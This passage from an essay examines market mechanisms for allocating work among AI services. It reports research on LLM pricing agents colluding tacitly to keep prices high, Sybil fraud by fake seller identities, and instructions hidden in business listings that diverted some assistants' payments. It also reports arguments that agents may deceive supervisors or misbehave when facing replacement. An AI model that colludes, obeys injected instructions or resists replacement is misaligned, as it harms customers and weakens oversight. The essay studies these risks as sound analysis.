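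Prices also depend on what people can afford. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. If a truck's agent picks the route with the lowest fee, diesel fumes will end up in the streets where people most need the money. Coase's result concerns the total value of production, which can be as high as possible even if the same people bear the harm every time. Krier would therefore settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments, and he thinks democratic politics should set the initial rights.

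### Limits that should not be for sale

Krier leaves it to the state to stop someone who plans to release a pathogen, because such a person is not a party to bargain with. On a smaller scale, a company writing rules for its AI services also has to choose between forbidding an act and allowing it for a charge. If the company charges $5,000 for skipping a security review, a service that expects to gain $8,000 by shipping early will pay and ship. That is the right outcome if the charge equals the expected harm. But breaches are rare and their costs vary enormously, so the company has little basis for choosing $5,000, and the customers whose records are at risk never agreed to the trade.

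Permissions differ from other limits because the company may have no right to sell them. Payroll records, for example, belong to a customer's business and concern its employees. The customer could agree to let a service read them for some purpose in return for a discount, but a payment from the service to the company, however large, does not replace that agreement.

Prices are also a poor way to enforce a strict rule, because requests can exceed a limit until the price settles. A company should therefore write permissions and safety rules into each service's subproblem as constraints. The service then considers only permitted plans, whatever the prices, and chooses the one with the highest value minus charges.

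The company can still calculate what such a rule costs. If a safety rule caps service 1 at 2 units of compute, the work is worth 36 instead of 42, so the rule costs 6. Managers can use that figure when they review the rule, without letting service 1 buy an exemption. The cost is also a reason not to turn every harm into a strict rule. If the only harm is the 3 per unit to the shop, the cap leaves a total of 30, the same as having no rule.

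## Which jobs stay central when prices do the allocating?

Managers can use prices to work out what a safety rule costs, but someone still has to write the rule. When prices allocate the hours, someone also has to divide the work into parts that services can trade, set the objective and the budgets, check results before payment, keep records of past work, and police the market. Different people or programs can do these jobs, and most of the jobs don't require a view of the whole. But a company can't leave them to the bidders, because each bidder would gain by doing them in its own favour.

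### Cutting the work and setting the goal

A contract has to cover enough work to justify the cost of trading it. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents post tasks, bid for one another's tasks, do the work and pay for it. A model makes each of these decisions, so even a small task incurs token costs. Suppose a task is worth 10 cents, doing it costs 1 cent, and the decisions cost 12. A contract for one task loses 3 cents. A contract for ten similar tasks needs the decisions only once, so it is worth 100 cents, costs 22 and leaves 78. Liu and colleagues found that contracts for single tasks weren't viable in their market, so they put ten units of similar work in each. Whoever writes such contracts has to know which tasks are similar enough to combine.

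In a sequential auction, the agents' bids determine which step comes next. But Gemp and colleagues still decided what kinds of agent could bid, which documents each could search, and what answer earned the reward.

The company also has to state what it wants, which it can't do completely. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare an agent's goals to a contract, which can never cover every contingency. Shopping agents that act on incomplete instructions buy the wrong things, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. The effect on prices disappears only if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

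Suppose 100 services each request about 10 hours, and each request is one hour too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the total of 1,000 hours is typically off by about 10 hours, and the price hardly moves. If all the services run on the same model and err in the same direction, the total is off by 100 hours. The price-setter sees only the total, so it can't tell this error from a real change in need.

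Prices don't set budgets either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people's assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way and is paid in a currency for agents, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. Unless both assistants have similar budgets, these payments don't reflect how much each person cares. An assistant with ten times as much currency as the other can win nearly every dispute, so whoever hands out the currency also decides how much each person's wishes count.

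### Paying for work that someone has to judge

The auctions that used bids to choose workers still relied on a judge outside the bidding. In *MarketBench*, the buyer pays only for repairs that pass a test suite. Gemp and colleagues used a central assessor to rate each agent's usefulness before every round, and on one set of questions the assessor cost far more than the agents' work.

Liu and colleagues had buyers judge the work. In their market, 25 agents, built on five models and with five kinds of skill, traded 234 tasks over 24 rounds. Each contract guaranteed the worker half of its winning bid. After inspecting the result, the buyer decided how much of the other half to pay, without seeing the benchmark's score.

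Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but among tasks that scored between zero and half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Of the work that scored at least half marks, 14 percent earned less than 95 percent of the agreed price. A worker that bids 10 for a job costing 7 earns 3 if the buyer pays in full and loses 2 if the buyer pays half. The buyer has a motive to underpay because it keeps whatever part of the task's reward it doesn't pass on. But instructing agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce underpayment, so some of it may be misjudgement.

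Trade still raised the quality-adjusted surplus per completed task to 1.58 times its level when each agent did its own tasks. Those agents couldn't delegate at all, so the result doesn't establish that the market would beat an orchestrator.

A poor judge also makes good work more expensive. In what economists call a principal–agent problem, one party acts for another that can't observe everything it does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that AI systems face this problem when they delegate to other AI systems, and that paying for results can replace observing effort directly.

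Suppose careful work costs a service 3 more than careless work and raises its chance of success from one third to two thirds. Under a flat fee, a profit-maximizing service works carelessly. With a bonus for success, care raises its expected pay by a third of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 9. Now suppose the checker gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong. Careful work then passes 58 percent of the time and careless work 42 percent, so care raises expected pay by only a sixth of the bonus, and the bonus must be at least 18. At these minimum bonuses, the buyer's average bonus payment for careful work rises from 6 to 10.50.

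Someone also has to divide the credit for joint work. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction platform for AI agents that could use the Shapley value, the formula in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the two cafes. Suppose code alone is worth 4, tests alone are worth nothing, and the two together are worth 10. The coding service adds 4 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so it receives the average, 7. The testing service adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so it receives 3.

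Yang and colleagues want payments that are both fair and proof against manipulation, but their formula needs accurate inputs. If the coding service could claim that its work alone is worth 6, its share would rise to 8. The platform therefore has to estimate the value of every possible team itself, including each service alone. Ten services can form 1,023 such teams, and most of them will never have worked together.

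### Sellers with many names

A record of past work is useful only if a seller with a bad record can't discard it. In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities that appear to be independent. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language models, over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator ran 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When fewer than 30 percent of a seller's recent reviews were favourable, the operator retired that name and opened a new one with a starting reputation of 80 percent.

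With three fake sellers, less than 5 percent of revenue went to fraud. With nine, 10 to 17 percent did, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers avoided most of the bad offers, but trade fell from about ten bids per round to six, partly because only three honest sellers remained. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the fake sellers' reputations fell to between 40 and 50 percent, but buyers didn't use this difference systematically.

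The researchers then instructed buyers to check each price against the normal range for the claimed quality and to look for patterns across listings. With six fake sellers, this cut the fraudsters' revenue by roughly 30 percent. This didn't solve the problem, because new names were still free. A market operator could require a deposit for each name and keep it in cases of fraud. If a fake seller earns 15 before its reputation collapses, a deposit of more than 15 makes the scheme unprofitable. But someone has to hold the deposits and decide which complaints are true.

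Records can also change who trades with whom. In Liu and colleagues' market, agents with a history of paying in full tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), although richer agents may also have found it easier to pay. When agents could see which model family their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. The operator therefore has to choose what a record contains as well as keep it accurate.

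### Sellers that avoid price wars

Auctions depend on rivals competing, and AI models sometimes don't. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but could communicate with its rival only through prices. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. In 42 runs, prices typically settled above the competitive level. Profits were close to those of a monopoly when the instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability. They were smaller, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions noted that lower prices increase sales.

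In the experiment, each unit costs 1 to make, and the demand formula determines how much a seller gains or loses by undercutting. At the competitive price of about 1.47, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone, each earns about 22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 from each. If both sellers charge that price and one cuts to about 1.66, its most profitable reply, it earns about 41 in that round. It gains 7 once but loses 11 in every later round that the two spend at the competitive price. A seller that expects even one round of retaliation does better to leave its price alone.

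Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' reasoning about price wars affected their prices by rewinding the simulations and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In a 2026 revision, they report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2 and that they found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. Services that bid for work could likewise keep their asking prices high.

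Later studies identify conditions that weaken this behaviour. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar pricing game with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" ones to maximise short-term profit. They also tested Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns prices by trial and error.

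| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

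A company that buys work from AI services could therefore invite at least five bidders with a mix of designs. Mixing model sizes didn't help, though, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Even five sellers may not be enough. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce, and prices averaged between 12 and 32 percent above the competitive level in three runs. Four of the firms had 95 percent of the market, and they limited their production.

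Sellers can also avoid competing with one another. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that could sell several goods and divided the market between them. In a market for tasks, one service might bid only on writing tests and another only on writing manuals. A buyer with a single job to fill can't tell whether this is collusion or ordinary specialisation, but an operator with the records of many auctions has a better chance.

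*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs under the profit-focused instructions, but in only 29 percent under the other version of the instructions. Garra then tried three ways of policing the market. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to that level. Adding an extra seller with random prices had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the benchmark for a market with such a seller. These results are preliminary and come from a single model.

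Damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the overcharge. If an authority detects one case in four, damages of more than four times the overcharge make overcharging unprofitable on average. To calculate the overcharge, however, the authority must know the competitive price, which depends on the sellers' costs and on demand. A market operator usually lacks this information, unlike a researcher who wrote the demand formula. Adding a seller requires less knowledge, which favours Trivedi and colleagues' suggestion that a platform enter its own model in its auctions.

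Hadfield and Koh point to a risk that the table doesn't cover. A company that sells AI agents to many firms could profit from agents that are good at keeping prices high, because its customers would pay more for them. Competing customers would then collude through their supplier, even if none of them had asked for it.

### Prices below cost and offers that come first

Competition can also be too fierce. In a second test, Karten and colleagues had five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost 1, and each firm also had overheads of 2 a day. A firm that ran out of money left for good. Customers bought from the cheapest of the three firms they could see. The table gives the results of three runs for each model.

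| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms using the first two models undercut each other until most failed, and the survivors then raised prices. The outcome was worse when customers could compare all five firms, even though comparison usually protects buyers. The researchers tried to fix this by instructing some firms to keep their prices above cost and never match a rival's price cuts. When all five firms had these instructions and customers saw three firms, bankruptcies among the Gemini firms fell to 7 percent. When customers saw all five, more than 65 percent of firms still failed under every model.

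This remedy resembles the behaviour that Fish and colleagues identified as harmful, since in both cases sellers decline to undercut each other. If the five firms equally shared the average of 30 customers a day and each customer bought one unit, a firm would need a price of about 1.33 to cover its overheads. Prices in the stable markets ranged from 1.45 to 2.69, so some of them may have been well above what the firms needed to survive. An operator that sets a minimum price has to know the sellers' costs, or it may protect a cartel.

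Buyers' agents create different problems. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistants order meals or hire contractors for up to 100 customers from up to 300 businesses. A purchase is worth twice the average price of what the customer asked for if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the average price is 10, for example, a customer who accepts an offer at 11 gains 9, while one who accepts a later offer at 8 gains 12. If the purchase lacks a required feature, the customer loses the full price.

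Depending on the model, assistants chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. In such a market, a business gains more by replying fast than by charging less. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

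The researchers also let some businesses include in their descriptions invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, but disguised instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the more capable ones resisted better, so newer assistants may do better still. But both strong and weak models preferred the first offer.

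An auctioneer can remove the advantage of speed by collecting sealed bids until a deadline and then presenting them in random order. It can keep bidders from hiding instructions in their bids by accepting only numbers and fixed categories. But the buyer then loses the information about quality that descriptions provide. Smith designed the Contract Net so that bids could describe the bidder in detail, and Liu and colleagues also let bidders explain their approach in free text.

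### Sealed markets, exchanges and trials

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how to keep failures like these from spreading. They classify markets among agents on two scales. One is whether somebody designed the market or it emerged from many separate decisions. The other is permeability, or how much the market and the human economy affect each other. A payroll company that charges its own services $60 an hour in its accounts has a designed and nearly sealed market. If the price is wrong, some hours are wasted but no other business is affected. If the services spend the company's money on outside providers, the market is permeable.

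The researchers expect a permeable market that nobody planned, unless governments and companies act. They cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning, when automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in financial markets. They suggest that agents could trade in a separate currency, with controls and some human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money. They accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents need to deal with people and businesses outside it. No single company controls how permeable the whole system is, so sealing it requires many parties to act together. Sealing can keep a crash from spreading, but it doesn't prevent one, and it doesn't help customers inside the market who face a cartel.

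Yang and colleagues adapt the model of online advertising, where an exchange collects bids and picks a winner within 100 milliseconds. In their design, one platform turns a person's request into tasks, another tracks agents' abilities and performance, hubs assemble teams and bid for the tasks, and a data platform helps divide the credit. An exchange ranks the bids and chooses the winner. They describe agent economies as lacking central oversight, but their design assigns most of the remaining jobs to shared platforms. Whoever owned the exchange would see every bid, and would have a conflict of interest if it also entered its own agents.

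Liu and colleagues built their market so that designers could test such rules before anyone depends on them. By default, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest every six rounds. Replacing three agents every three rounds considerably reduced both work quality and the agents' wealth. But Qi and colleagues found that replacing failed agents improved results, so the right replacement rate seems to depend on the market, and an operator would have to find it by trial.

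### Is a market of services safer than one planner?

Part of the case for prices is safety. A service with a budget of 10 hours can't use 1,000, whatever it tries to do. No service needs all the information, so a faulty or hostile one has less to misuse. If one service fails, the company can invite another to bid. Drexler makes a related case for bounded services, whose rivals can criticise their proposals. Yang and colleagues argue that no single model can stay flexible, specialised and well motivated at large scale. Tomašev and colleagues believe that well-designed agent markets could be steered towards social goals, with guardrails that act faster than people can.

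These protections have limits. A budget caps what a service spends but not the harm it does, which can be much larger, as when a scraping service spends almost nothing to overload a small shop's server. The company can replace a service only while alternatives exist. Hadfield and Koh expect the market to tend towards concentration, because agents that do more work generate more data, which makes them better and cheaper. A step left with one provider would lack competition, the same problem that stopped Gemp and colleagues' translation market.

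When prices allocate the work, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. If a payroll release goes wrong, the coding service may have stayed within its task, the testing service may have bought the right number of hours at the going price, and the price-setter may have followed its rule. Regulators are unlikely to accept this as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The company that sets up a market can accept responsibility for what the market produces, but it then needs enough records to find out what happened.

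A market may also produce a result that nobody chose. The agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high even though no one had told them to. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." They add that, to bargain better, owners may give their agents tougher goals than their own. If two owners each tell an agent to refuse less than 6 out of a gain of 10, the agents never agree, although both owners would have accepted 5.

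A third objection is that bidding could give services lasting goals. Drexler's services do a task and stop, but a bidder that keeps its earnings has a reason to care about its future balance. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents can develop goals of their own and deceive the systems that supervise them, citing tests in which models misbehaved when their instructions conflicted with their goals or when they faced replacement. A market that removes its poorest agent every few rounds also threatens agents with replacement. Those tests used staged scenarios, and no experiment described here establishes that bidders misbehave for this reason. Still, a designer who chose bounded services to avoid systems with lasting goals would have reason to worry.

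Returning to an orchestrator doesn't remove the problem. Rauba and colleagues consider supervised systems, where one model assigns tasks to others. The supervisor can't see everything its workers have read or how they reached their answers, so they can mislead it too. It also has more information about the overall task than any bidder, so its own errors and goals matter more.

How easily services can accumulate wealth or sustain a cartel depends largely on what they keep between jobs. In the two-service compute example, each service maximises its value minus its charge for one task. It keeps no earnings and has no later round in which to punish a rival. The agents in the pricing experiments received up to 100 rounds of prices and their own notes from the previous round. A company could start a fresh service for each auction, let unspent allowances lapse, and keep past bids secret from bidders.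 These rules would make both harder, although services that share a model might still bid alike. The rules would also have a drawback, because the bidders that did best in Gemp and colleagues' experiments had learned from many earlier auctions.
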